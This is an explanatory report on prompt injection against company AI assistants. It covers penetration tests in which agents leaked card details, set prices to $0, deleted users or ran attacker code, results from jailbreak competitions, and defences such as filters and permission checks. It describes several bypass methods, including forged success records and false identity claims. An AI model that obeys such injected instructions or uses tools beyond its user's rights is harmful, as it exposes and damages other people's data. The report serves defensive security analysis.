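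When the researchers first asked the agent which tools it had, it didn't tell them. They then worded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed every action it could perform, with descriptions. This was direct prompt injection using the imitated formatting described earlier. The disclosure harmed nobody by itself, but the researchers now knew what to ask for next.

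They then requested the details of reservations 23 to 25. When building the agent, they had chosen a SharePoint action that fetches a single item over one that fetches several, so that each customer would see only one reservation at a time. But nothing limited the number of calls, so the agent ran the action repeatedly and returned the card details for all three reservations in one message.

Finally, the researchers told the agent to change the price of the trip, and it cut the price from $1,000 to $0. The agent had an action for updating reservations so that customers could change their dates or number of guests, and the same action could write to the price field.

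Tenable built the target agent and supplied its dummy data. It also sells security products and advertises one at the end of the article. It doesn't report how many wordings failed before one worked. A professional developer would probably not have stored card details where a customer-facing agent could read them, but Copilot Studio is meant for people who aren't professional developers.

### Injection and missing authorisation

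Tenable's title attributes the leaked cards to prompt injection, but Tenable describes the request for several reservations as "No tricks, no hacks". If the agent's instructions contained the identity rule that Ynet describes, the agent broke the rule without anyone having to override it. The more basic fault was that SharePoint returned any reservation whose number the agent supplied, and no software checked whether the reservation belonged to the person asking.

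Harm through a tool requires the model to write the call and the software to carry it out:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(execution | call)

Injection raises the chance that the model wrongly writes a tool call. Whether the call is then carried out depends on authorisation, a check by ordinary software that this user may take this action. Without such a check, the call is almost always carried out, and the operator depends entirely on the model. If the model wrongly writes the call in 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. With a correct check, calls involving other people's records are never carried out, however the message is worded.

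One way to separate the two faults is to assume that the model obeys the user in everything. Any harm that is then possible comes from missing authorisation, and better training can only make it rarer. Tenable's agent fails this test on the cards and the price. It would also have revealed its list of actions, but that list matters little once the actions are safe.

A similar flaw has exposed real customers' data. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) retells a security researcher's account of a public chatbot that looked up orders. He asked in slightly roundabout words for the email address on someone else's order, and the chatbot gave it to him. He then got street addresses, as well as shipping details for several orders at once. The roundabout wording may have helped, but the lookup never checked whether the person asking owned the order.

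The order numbers had three fixed letters and six digits, so there were a million possible numbers, and the chatbot didn't limit the rate of requests. A script trying one number per second could test them all in under 12 days, or in just over a day with ten numbers per message. This case is better evidence than Tenable's of what happens outside a laboratory, though it rests on one researcher's published account.

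Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same division in a larger test system in 2025. It built an investment assistant with a database of invented customers and ran nine attacks on it. In most of them, the attacker was an ordinary user typing into the chat. Unit 42 built the assistant in two software frameworks but with the same instructions, models and tools, and concluded that most of the weaknesses came from the design rather than the framework.

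One attack obtained another customer's data by changing a reference number in the request. Unit 42's remedies for the other eight attacks include stricter instructions to the model, but for this one it lists only testing the tool for flaws. It also notes that attackers don't always need prompt injection, because loosely written instructions may permit the harmful request anyway. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which also sells protection for AI agents, and its researchers chose the weaknesses they built into the test system.

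### Questions that become database commands

The lookup tool in version C accepts a name and fetches a record. Some assistants instead let the model write the whole database command in SQL, the standard language for such commands. This makes the assistant more flexible and expands T to anything SQL can express.

Pedro and colleagues built a small job-advertising site to test prompt injection. Its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and used a database login with full rights to every table. With Langchain's standard instructions, a request in plain English was enough to make the model write a command that listed all the users or changed somebody's phone number. Typing a command to delete the table of users also worked. Each attack succeeded in all 30 attempts.

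A parameterised query doesn't help here, because it protects a command that a programmer has written, and the model writes this one.

Pedro and colleagues then added a rule to the model's instructions that it must write only commands that read data. A simple message telling the model to ignore the rule failed. A longer message worked in all 30 runs. It included a forged record showing that the same forbidden request had already succeeded, and the model apparently continued the pattern.

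They also tried to protect users' privacy by adding the logged-in user's number to the prompt, with a rule to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query with the condition user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1. No record can satisfy both halves, so the database returned nothing, and the defence seemed to work. User 1 then claimed to be user 2. The model dropped the half of the condition that contained his real number, and he got the address. The program had his identity from the login, but it passed this to the model only as text, which his message could contradict.

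Both ways around the rules worked on all seven models in the study, including GPT-4. These results are now dated. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, although they did not work on improving the wording.

Newer models still misuse tools in other settings. In April 2026, the same two researchers tested seven models in TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant they had built to be vulnerable. Its only tool fetched any web address the model supplied. The server that ran the assistant also ran an administration service, which accepted requests only from that server, so an outsider couldn't reach it directly but could send requests through the assistant. In the published example, the attacker claimed that the site's engineers had authorised him to do maintenance and gave the assistant the address for deleting a user. The assistant fetched the address,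 which deleted the user.

The researchers tried each of four attacks ten times on each of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in none. Across all the models, 50 of 70 attempts to delete or change something succeeded, compared with 37 of 70 attempts to read user records. GPT-oss 120B never passed on the user records but carried out the change all ten times, so an operator can't assume that a model that withholds data will also refuse to make changes.

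In another attack, the administration service carried out the request but returned an empty reply, and the assistant truthfully reported that it had received nothing. The researchers had to check a server log to confirm that the operation had gone through, so a chat transcript may not show what a tool has done.

### Questions that become programs

Tools that run code can give an attacker control of the machine. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes an early example in Vanna.AI, a software library for asking questions about a database. Vanna had a model turn a typed question into a database command, then ran the command. By default, it also had a model write new Python code to chart each result, and it ran that code without isolating it from the rest of the machine.

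Vanna put the user's question and the database command in the system message of its request for chart code, a programming error that GitHub's code scanner now looks for. To exploit it, JFrog's researchers needed text that would survive the earlier step, which generated the database command. When they told the model that its instructions had been a joke, it replied with a laugh, which the database rejected as an invalid command. They then asked for a valid command that returned fixed text. The text contained an instruction for the model that writes the chart code, and that model added the researchers' code to its own. The code ran and listed the files in the current directory.

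INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), an entry in a Spanish government-backed vulnerability database, rates the severity of the flaw in Vanna at 8.1 out of 10. The GCVE record (2024) rates its technical impact as total but lists only a demonstration, with no known attacks at the time. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to using the software more safely.

JFrog used the case to distinguish "isolated" prompt injection, where the model isn't connected to anything it could damage, from "integrated" prompt injection, where the model's output feeds into commands or decisions. Version A is the isolated kind and version C is the integrated kind.

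The problem persisted after Vanna. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building AI agents. They demonstrated one with an agent that finds hotels. When a user named a city, the model passed the name to a search tool, which selected the hotels there. The framework did this by pasting the name into a line of Python code and running it. The researchers typed one prompt that made the model supply a "city" containing their own code, which opened the Calculator program on the computer running the agent.

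The framework's developers had blocked a list of risky words to prevent this, but the researchers found a way to write the code without them. The flaw affected agents that used one kind of document store with its default settings, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

What a tool can do depends on how its software handles the text it receives, and its name or description may be misleading. An operator would probably have classed the hotel search as read-only, for example. Microsoft advises treating any detail the model can influence as if the attacker had written it, because "your LLM is not a security boundary".

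The other flaw involved a Semantic Kernel function that copies files from a cloud sandbox, where agents can run code, to the computer running the agent. In one version of the framework, a developer had accidentally labelled this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An attacker could have the model write a harmful script in the sandbox, then copy it to the folder of programs that Windows starts when someone logs in. Each step used a tool that worked as designed. Microsoft removed the label.

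Unit 42's investment assistant could run Python to draw charts. The researchers used this ability to request the access token of the assistant's service account from an internal address that cloud providers offer to programs. With a stolen token, an attacker can make requests as the service account from his own software, without using the chat or persuading a model. The assistant's rules don't apply to those requests, and its chat logs don't record them.

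### From answering to executing

An email tool does little to help an employee who types his own attack steal information, because he can already read on his screen whatever the assistant finds. But it does let him write to others in the company's name, as Inti De Ceukelaire did when he made a customer service bot send a phishing message.

An attacker who plants a document can't see the victim's screen, so he needs a way to get the data out. Microsoft describes such an attack on a Copilot Studio agent, in which instructions hidden in an outside tool's description make the agent forward financial records to the attacker. Each of the agent's actions looks normal on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance reports another case, in which researchers got their own Copilot Studio agent to leak data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft rated that flaw critical and fixed it within two months.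 Judging by the researchers' tests, the fix was mainly a filter that recognised their prompts.

A successful penetration test proves that an attack is possible in one configuration. Tenable needed only one success to show that its agent was unsafe, no matter how many earlier attempts had failed. But the test doesn't measure how many companies have built similar agents, or how often their users try to abuse them. In TicketOracle, the same application with the same tool gave results ranging from 0 out of 40 to 40 out of 40, depending on the model.

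Failed attacks prove even less. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at the 95% confidence level. TicketOracle's ten attempts at each attack weren't independent, because the researchers made them one after another in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the attempts went on, so starting a fresh conversation each time might have produced different results.

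The table ranks possible outcomes by giving the worst one that a typed message has produced at each level of capability. A company that gives its assistant more tools moves down the table, whether or not its model improves.

| What the assistant can do | Worst outcome from typed text | Evidence | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Reveals its hidden instructions, or makes false promises in the company's name | Eurostar's system prompt; the one-dollar Chevrolet | Live chatbots |
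| Read | Discloses other people's private records | Customers' addresses in the order chatbot retold by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian; passwords in Barradell-Johns's SharePoint test | A live chatbot; a client's network |
| Write | Falsifies or destroys records | A $0 trip in Tenable's test; a deleted table of users in the study by Pedro and colleagues | Systems the researchers built |
| Send | Sends fraudulent messages from the company's own address | De Ceukelaire's phishing message | A live customer service bot |
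| Execute | Gives the attacker control of the computer that runs the assistant | Vanna.AI, reported by JFrog; Semantic Kernel, reported by Microsoft | Real software on the researchers' own machines |

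## Public competitions: how often persistent attackers succeed

The organisers of a public competition record every attempt, whereas penetration testers rarely report how many attempts failed before one succeeded. Hundreds or thousands of contestants pursue the same goals and can try many times, and a judge applies the same criteria to every result. Contestants also adapt each message to the model's previous answer, so they test a model harder than a benchmark with fixed messages does.

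Public prompt injection competitions became popular in 2023. More than 3,000 people entered HackAPrompt, a contest to break chatbots, and submitted over 600,000 prompts, according to its organiser, Learn Prompting. In Tensor Trust, an online game from the same year, players wrote instructions to protect an imaginary bank account and attacked other players' accounts. Both competitions used models that are now obsolete.

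### A month of attacks on 22 models

The competition most relevant to a documentation assistant ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 leading models. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and prizes totaled $171,800. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had a job, simulated tools and a system prompt with rules, and the contestant was given a goal that required the agent to break those rules.

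In one scenario, which closely resembles version C, a medical clerk agent can look up any of 100 patients by number. Its system prompt contains the current user's number and forbids it to look up anyone else. The contestant plays that user and has to obtain another patient's records. No software checks the number, so the scenario measures only how often a model breaks a written rule. In another scenario, the operator's policy caps the price of insulin at $35 a vial, and the contestant has to make a sales agent knowingly charge $350.

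For some goals, a program judged the result by checking the agent's tool calls, for example to see whether the agent had overwritten the record of someone other than the current user. For other goals, three language models read the conversation and voted on the result. Contestants could appeal to a stronger model, and then to a person at the UK institute.

The model judges were easier to fool than the programs. One contestant had to make an agent write in French, which its rules prohibited, and passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another convinced the insulin seller that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so it overcharged by mistake. The total therefore includes some successes that shouldn't count.

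### Success rates for typed attacks

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The rates that Zou and colleagues publish are higher because they divide the successes by user sessions, and a session can include several attempts. In per cent of sessions:

| Goal | Typed by the contestant | Hidden in outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopt a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0 | not tested |
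| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All goals | 5.7 | 27.1 |

The middle column applies to an employee typing into a chat window. Direct injection succeeded much less often than indirect injection, and worked best for extracting confidential information. The gap between the columns may partly reflect the scenarios, since contestants attacked different agents in each.

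Contestants also achieved every goal on every model at least once, so no model was immune. But this is weak evidence of what one person could do. If the 1.8 million attempts were spread evenly, each pairing of model and scenario would have received about 1,900. With that many independent attempts, even a 0.25% success rate gives a 99% chance of at least one success.

### Later competitions and an automated attacker

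*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports on attacks collected through a game from the security company Lakera. Players attacked some of the game's ten simulated applications by typing and others by planting text. Each of the 947 players got one of seven models at random. Of 194,331 different attacks, 10,935 (5.6%) scored above the pass mark of 75 out of 100.

A later Gray Swan competition allowed only attacks hidden in outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't apply to direct injection, but the competition provides some of the best data on repeated attempts and on how attacks transfer between models.

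The broadest test of typed attacks in 2026 was an experiment with a single attacker, not a public competition. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models, with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then extracted the code from 296 of them, or 86% of the 346 that could be tested. During one stretch, the agent worked unattended for about five and a half hours and added 59 models to the total.

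The 86% figure is the share of targets that attackers broke at least once. A model that protected its secret code in 95% of independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once in 20 attempts. The result is therefore compatible with the high scores on the benchmarks of conflicting instructions. The models included many cheap and specialised ones, such as those for role-play, but attackers also extracted the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

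More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, usually French. This doesn't prove that French is especially effective, because the agent began with a translation-based technique and stopped attacking each model once it had the code. That technique therefore accounted for the successes against the easiest models.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, as in the earlier example of wrongly written tool calls, this is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and 99% after 459.

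Measured success grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the two for three Claude models on Gray Swan benchmarks. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes results for indirect injection.

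| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of an assistant's rules never break and the other half break in 2% of attempts, for an average of 1%. An attacker who picks a rule at random and attacks it 100 times has a 43% chance of breaking it, compared with 63% from the formula, because extra attempts don't help against a rule that never breaks. Unequal targets always reduce the average chance in this way because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p.

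Learning between attempts raises an attacker's overall chance of success. If each of his first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding, and what he learns raises that to 5% for each of the next 50, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that the winner, who competed alone, found it more effective to build up and test prompts step by step than to start with long, complicated ones.

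Attackers also learn from one another. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the records of Tensor Trust, a game in which players could read every attack on their own account. Overall, 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded. After an attack broke a player's defence, the player reused its text against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for comparable texts that were circulating but had never reached the player. A phrase that works on a company's assistant could spread among colleagues in the same way.

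For most models, operators have little data on the effect of repeated attack attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, and only Anthropic's showed how the attacks' success rate rose as attempts increased.

### How many attempts an employee gets

Contestants lose nothing by failing, but a company can limit how many messages an employee sends, read its logs, suspend the employee's account or dismiss them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an employee limited to 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% for 100 attempts.

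Detection can lower the attacker's chance of success further. If the company notices and stops him with probability d after each failed attempt, his chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts, is p / (p + (1 − p)d). When p is 1%, that chance is 17% if d is 5% and 50% if d is 1%. If nobody reads the logs, d is zero and he will succeed eventually. Many companies may be close to zero, given how little monitoring Barradell-Johns found even in mature organisations.

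An employee can also practise outside the company, where limits on messages to its assistant don't apply. If he knows which model the assistant uses, he can buy access to it, write a plausible system prompt, and refine his message where his employer keeps no logs. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. Those were planted attacks against an identical setup, so a typed message rehearsed against a guessed system prompt would probably succeed less often.

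### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. An employee who practises on a weak model at home may therefore learn little that helps against a strong one at work. Contestants sometimes adapted the same attack to several models, which may make transfer between models look more common.

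Some attacks are templates that attackers can reuse by changing only the request. Zou and colleagues found one that made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of the scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%, with a single message each time. Such attacks are rare. The 210 strongest attacks that Bazinska and colleagues selected from their game scored an average of 0.56 across models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average attack in the data they released scored 0.18.

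### Whether more capable models resist better

The competitions suggest that more capable models are, if anything, less vulnerable, but the relationship is weak. Perez and Ribeiro thought the opposite in 2022. GPT-4.5 is much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but Zou and colleagues found that it wasn't correspondingly more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and attack success rates per attempt. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a large benefit from capability or with none.

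The developer's training seems to matter more than the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the knowledge test, but 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, the more capable models resisted better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku.

Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models and found a clearer link between capability and security, although two of the most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. Model size made no meaningful difference. Letting models reason before answering generally improved security, except in the smallest models. Zou and colleagues had found little benefit from reasoning, but they compared fewer and older models.

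The 2025 results overstate how vulnerable the best models are now. In 2025, the competition's strongest attacks got most models to break nearly every rule within ten attempts. By August 2026, according to TechFeed, Claude models resisted those attacks so well that a new benchmark had replaced the old one. Other developers improved less. On the new benchmark, which covers only indirect injection, Schneier on Security quotes an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor.

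### Skilled contestants and their prizes

Most employees are less skilled at prompt injection than the winners of such competitions, and a few contestants strongly influence the results. In the competition for indirect attacks, four people each supplied every example of one of the five most widely applicable templates. But contestants lose little by sending half-finished ideas, which lowers the success rate per attempt. In that competition, they requested a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. An employee who prepares one careful message could do better or worse than the average attempt, so neither figure predicts that employee's chances.

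Prizes also affect which attacks people try. Gray Swan's 2025 competition paid for the number of successes and for speed, which rewarded reusing one attack template across many scenarios. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest in which players typed nearly 330,000 prompts to extract secret phrases from a chatbot, and scored more for using fewer words. Its results are weak evidence about an employee who spreads a request over a week of polite questions.

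## Trials of defences: which protections hold against a hostile user

A defence that cuts an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 1% per attempt makes little difference if he can try hundreds of times. If the operator removes a sensitive document, such as a restructuring memo, from the document store, the attacker can't extract it however many times he tries.

The formula for harm through a tool is P(call) × P(execution | call). Stricter system prompts, filters and model training lower the first factor by making the model less likely to comply with a hostile message. Permission checks and limits on tools lower the second by reducing what the model can reach if it does comply.

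### Making the model less likely to comply

A stricter system prompt is the easiest of these measures to add. In HiddenLayer's benchmark, telling the model to ignore override attempts raised compliance with the operator's rule by about 15 percentage points, though only against fixed messages. Hierarchy training has a similar aim, but most operators must leave it to the model's developer. They can add classifiers themselves, which are separate programs, also called filters or guardrails, that label text as safe or suspicious. An input classifier reads the user's message before the model does, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user does.

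Ahmed and colleagues combined such measures in a three-layer framework. Layer 1 undoes common disguises such as Base64 encoding and compares each message with a list of known attack phrases. A small trained model then estimates the probability that the message is an injection. Layer 2 tags each piece of the context as operator, document or user text, and tells the model to refuse instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. It ranks documents above the user, the reverse of OpenAI's order. Layer 2 also scans retrieved passages for attack phrases. Layer 3 checks the answer for text resembling the system prompt, harmful content and departures from the assistant's usual manner.

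The researchers tested the framework on a customer support chatbot with 500 documents, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. They took attacks from two public benchmarks, added some of their own, and had GPT-4o reword them all for variety. About two-thirds were direct attacks, and the rest arrived in documents. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of test attacks that achieved their goal, averaged over the three models. The researchers ran NeMo Guardrails, an existing open-source framework, with its default protections.

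| Protection | Attack success rate | Normal queries wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Layer 1 only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Layer 2 only | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Layer 3 only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 35.1% | 8.4% |

The three layers added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds, which few users would notice, since the model takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer.

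The test was small, with 284 attacks and 224 normal queries. About 32 attacks got through, a success rate of 11.3% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 15%. The most common reason, in 12 cases, was new wording that Layer 1 didn't recognise. The reported false alarm rate is lower for all three layers together than for Layer 1 alone. This can't be right, because Layer 1 judges a message in the same way whether or not the other layers are on, so adding them can't reduce the number of normal queries stopped. The difference is less than one of the 224 queries, but one of the two figures must be slightly wrong.

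A more serious problem is that the defence and the test partly use the same measure. The researchers counted the system prompt as leaked if the answer's embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the prompt's, and Layer 3 blocks answers at the same threshold. Layer 3 therefore stops almost everything the test would count as a leak, while a paraphrase that scores 0.80 is neither blocked nor counted. Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text, likewise serves as both filter and judge. The attacks on confidential data targeted the system prompt, so the results don't show how well the framework would protect the memo in version B.

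The attackers in Ahmed and colleagues' test also didn't know of the defence or adjust to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attackers who adapted to each defence. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. Ahmed and colleagues' framework wasn't among them, but its 11.3% comes from the same kind of fixed test as those original rates. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so an employee at a chat window would do worse. They still consider filters useful, within limits, because filters block some unsophisticated attempts.

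### Ten attacks among 10,000 messages

Filters can also raise far more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare, even if the attackers aren't clever. Suppose employees send the company's assistant 10,000 messages a day, and 10 of them are attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal messages would raise, on average, about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones a day.

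In general, if a share π of messages are attacks, and the filter flags a share r of attacks and a share f of normal messages, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

which is 9% in this case. The filter would look far better on a typical test set. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a commercial guardrail model whose test set for injections has 411 attacks among 1,000 text messages. On that mixture, the imaginary filter would raise about 413 alarms, and 99% of them would be real. For even half of the alarms to be real in the company's traffic, the filter could wrongly flag only about one normal message in 1,000. At the 4.8% that Ahmed and colleagues report, it would wrongly stop about 480 messages a day.

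The harm from false alarms depends on what the filter does with the messages it flags. If it blocks them, 100 legitimate questions a day go unanswered. If it alerts the security team instead, someone has to read 110 messages a day to find 10 attacks, and may soon stop reading carefully.

Counting alarms per person helps, and Ahmed and colleagues' framework includes an alert for repeated alarms in one session. If 500 employees each send 20 messages a day and false alarms occur at random, the company will see an innocent employee get three or more in one day only about once every two days. Someone who sends ten hostile messages will almost certainly get that many. False alarms aren't random, though, and a lawyer who often asks which instructions replace earlier ones could set off the filter every day.

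A catch rate of 99% may also depend on how explicit the questions are. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025) describes a filter that stops sensitive company questions from reaching an outside model. It caught 99.0% of sensitive questions that named a project, but only 74.4% when the test also included questions without names. People who judged the same mixture caught 76.4%, so the drop was probably due more to the missing information than to the filter. None of these questions came from an attacker, and an employee who asks what will happen to "our office" may leave out the name without trying to evade anything.

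### Checking permissions before the search

A travel assistant doesn't need the restructuring memo, so its operator can turn version B back into version A by leaving the memo out of the index. But many companies want one assistant for all their documents, and then the search has to return only documents that the user is allowed to read.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce access rights, using the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. Metadata filtering, the method used in Microsoft's customer project, stores the access rules beside each passage. Separate namespaces keep restricted documents in their own index. Post-retrieval filtering lets the search return anything, then removes the forbidden passages before the model reads them. The book calls this last method the easiest to build but "insufficient alone".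 Its example system uses metadata filtering followed by post-retrieval filtering, and a separate namespace for the most restricted documents.

Even when the filter works perfectly, it matters whether it runs before or after the search. If an employee asks version B about restructuring, the five nearest passages may all come from the memo. A filter that runs after the search drops all five, and he gets no answer, even if the sixth passage was a public announcement. He could also infer from the unusual lack of an answer that a restricted document exists. When the filter runs first, the search covers only passages he may read, so the memo can't take up any of the five places.

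*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 studies of protections for RAG and found the same pattern. In one study, systems that checked permissions only after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably describes text that reached the application, which is less serious than text reaching a user. In another study, access rules inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

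In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, independent researcher Sibo Liu (2026) measured how checking permissions before ranking search results affects how much useful material an assistant finds. He simulated 10,000 histories of a personal assistant that remembers conversations with several people. Without permission checks, 82% of the contexts the search assembled contained something forbidden. With checks before ranking, none of 200,000 contexts did. The assistant also found more of what it was allowed to use, because forbidden items no longer took up places among the top five results. The data were synthetic, and the guarantee holds only if the software identifies everyone correctly.

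Some developers prefer to have a model decide what each user may see. The system in *ARBITER* (2025) does this for roles within a company with 85% accuracy, which its developers admit isn't good enough to deploy. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter did slightly better in the same evaluation. A learned filter also brings back the weakness that permission filtering was meant to remove, since an employee may be able to persuade it to grant unauthorized access.

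### Tool calls in the user's own name

For version C, the equivalent protection is to make each tool call under the employee's own account, using a token the application receives when they log in.

Microsoft tested this arrangement on 18 May 2026 with its own Copilot and the enterprise versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It asked each assistant to summarise a SharePoint file that the user had no permission to open, and none could. Microsoft was promoting its product against its rivals, and it tested an ordinary request, not an attack. But when an assistant queries SharePoint live, SharePoint controls access without reading the employee's message, so a cleverer request should fail too.

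Two of the three hostile requests in version C now fail. The employee can't look up his colleague's address or change her bank account, because he doesn't have permission to do either himself. The email to the sales team still goes out, since he is allowed to write to them. But it comes from his own address, so the recipients know who sent it and may trust the link less.

An account often permits more than a particular assistant needs, so the operator should also limit which records and fields each tool can use. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks, outside the model, on the person or thing a question concerns, the business area, and the individual fields. These checks have to run before the assistant asks a clarifying question, because that question can itself disclose information. For example, if an employee asks about "Anna" and the assistant offers a choice between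 Anna in sales and Anna on long-term sick leave, it has revealed the second Anna's sick leave. If only part of a request is allowed, the assistant has to refuse it, answer the permitted part and say that the answer is partial, or ask for a narrower question.

Applied to the penetration tests, these measures would have stopped most of the damage:

| Published test | What the attacker achieved | What would have stopped it |
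|---|---|---|
| Tenable's travel agent | Read other customers' card details and cut a price to $0 | A check that the reservation belongs to the customer, and no access to the price field |
| The order chatbot retold by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian | Read other customers' addresses | A check that the order belongs to the person asking |
| The job site of Pedro and colleagues | Deleted a table and read another user's email address | A database login that can only read, with row limits tied to the real login |
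| TicketOracle | Deleted a user through an internal service | A login for the internal service, and a fixed list of addresses for the tool |
| The hotel agent built with Semantic Kernel | Ran a program on the agent's computer | Treating the city name as data, never as code |
| Barradell-Johns's SharePoint test | Read a password file that the browser wouldn't open | Applying the browser's restriction to the agent, or removing the file |

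The SharePoint test is the exception because the testers' account was already allowed to read the file, so making calls under the user's own identity would not have changed the result. Microsoft's white paper reports a similar gap, in which the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised a protected file open in Excel although its label prohibited extracting the contents.

Many designers add a confirmation step before consequential actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three tiers of checks. Reading open data needs only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment may need a click, and irreversible or external actions such as payments need approval with more than one proof of identity. Tallam and Miller limit the number of confirmations because people approve them without reading when they see too many.

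Requiring a click to confirm an action protects an honest user when the assistant has misunderstood his request or followed a planted instruction, but it doesn't stop a hostile user, who will click to confirm. Extra proof of identity stops a stranger with a stolen password, but not a hostile employee, who can supply the proof himself. For the bank account in version C, confirmation therefore has to come from somebody else, such as the colleague whose salary is at stake.

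Logs don't prevent attacks, but they make an insider's attempts riskier. *AGL-1* (2026) lists the minimum to record for each retrieval: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision on access, the sources and their versions, and a reason code. The password file's own list of readers didn't show who had read it through the SharePoint agent, but a record like this would have. Denied calls are especially useful because they show that somebody tried to open a colleague's record, whereas a text filter can only infer intention from wording. Some denied calls will be honest mistakes, such as a mistyped name, but 20 from one user in an afternoon are reason to speak to that user.

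### When permissions are wrong, stale or too broad

All these checks rely on a stored record of who may do what, and some of those records will be wrong. Liu and colleagues built a test system in which 12.5% of permission labels were missing and the search let unlabelled text through. The model then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. At the same rate of missing labels, five of the memo's 40 passages in version B would be unlabelled, which is as many passages as one question returns.

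The operator can have the search skip unlabelled passages instead. Some employees will then lose access to documents they are entitled to read, but they will complain and somebody will fix the labels. Employees have less reason to report that they can see too much.

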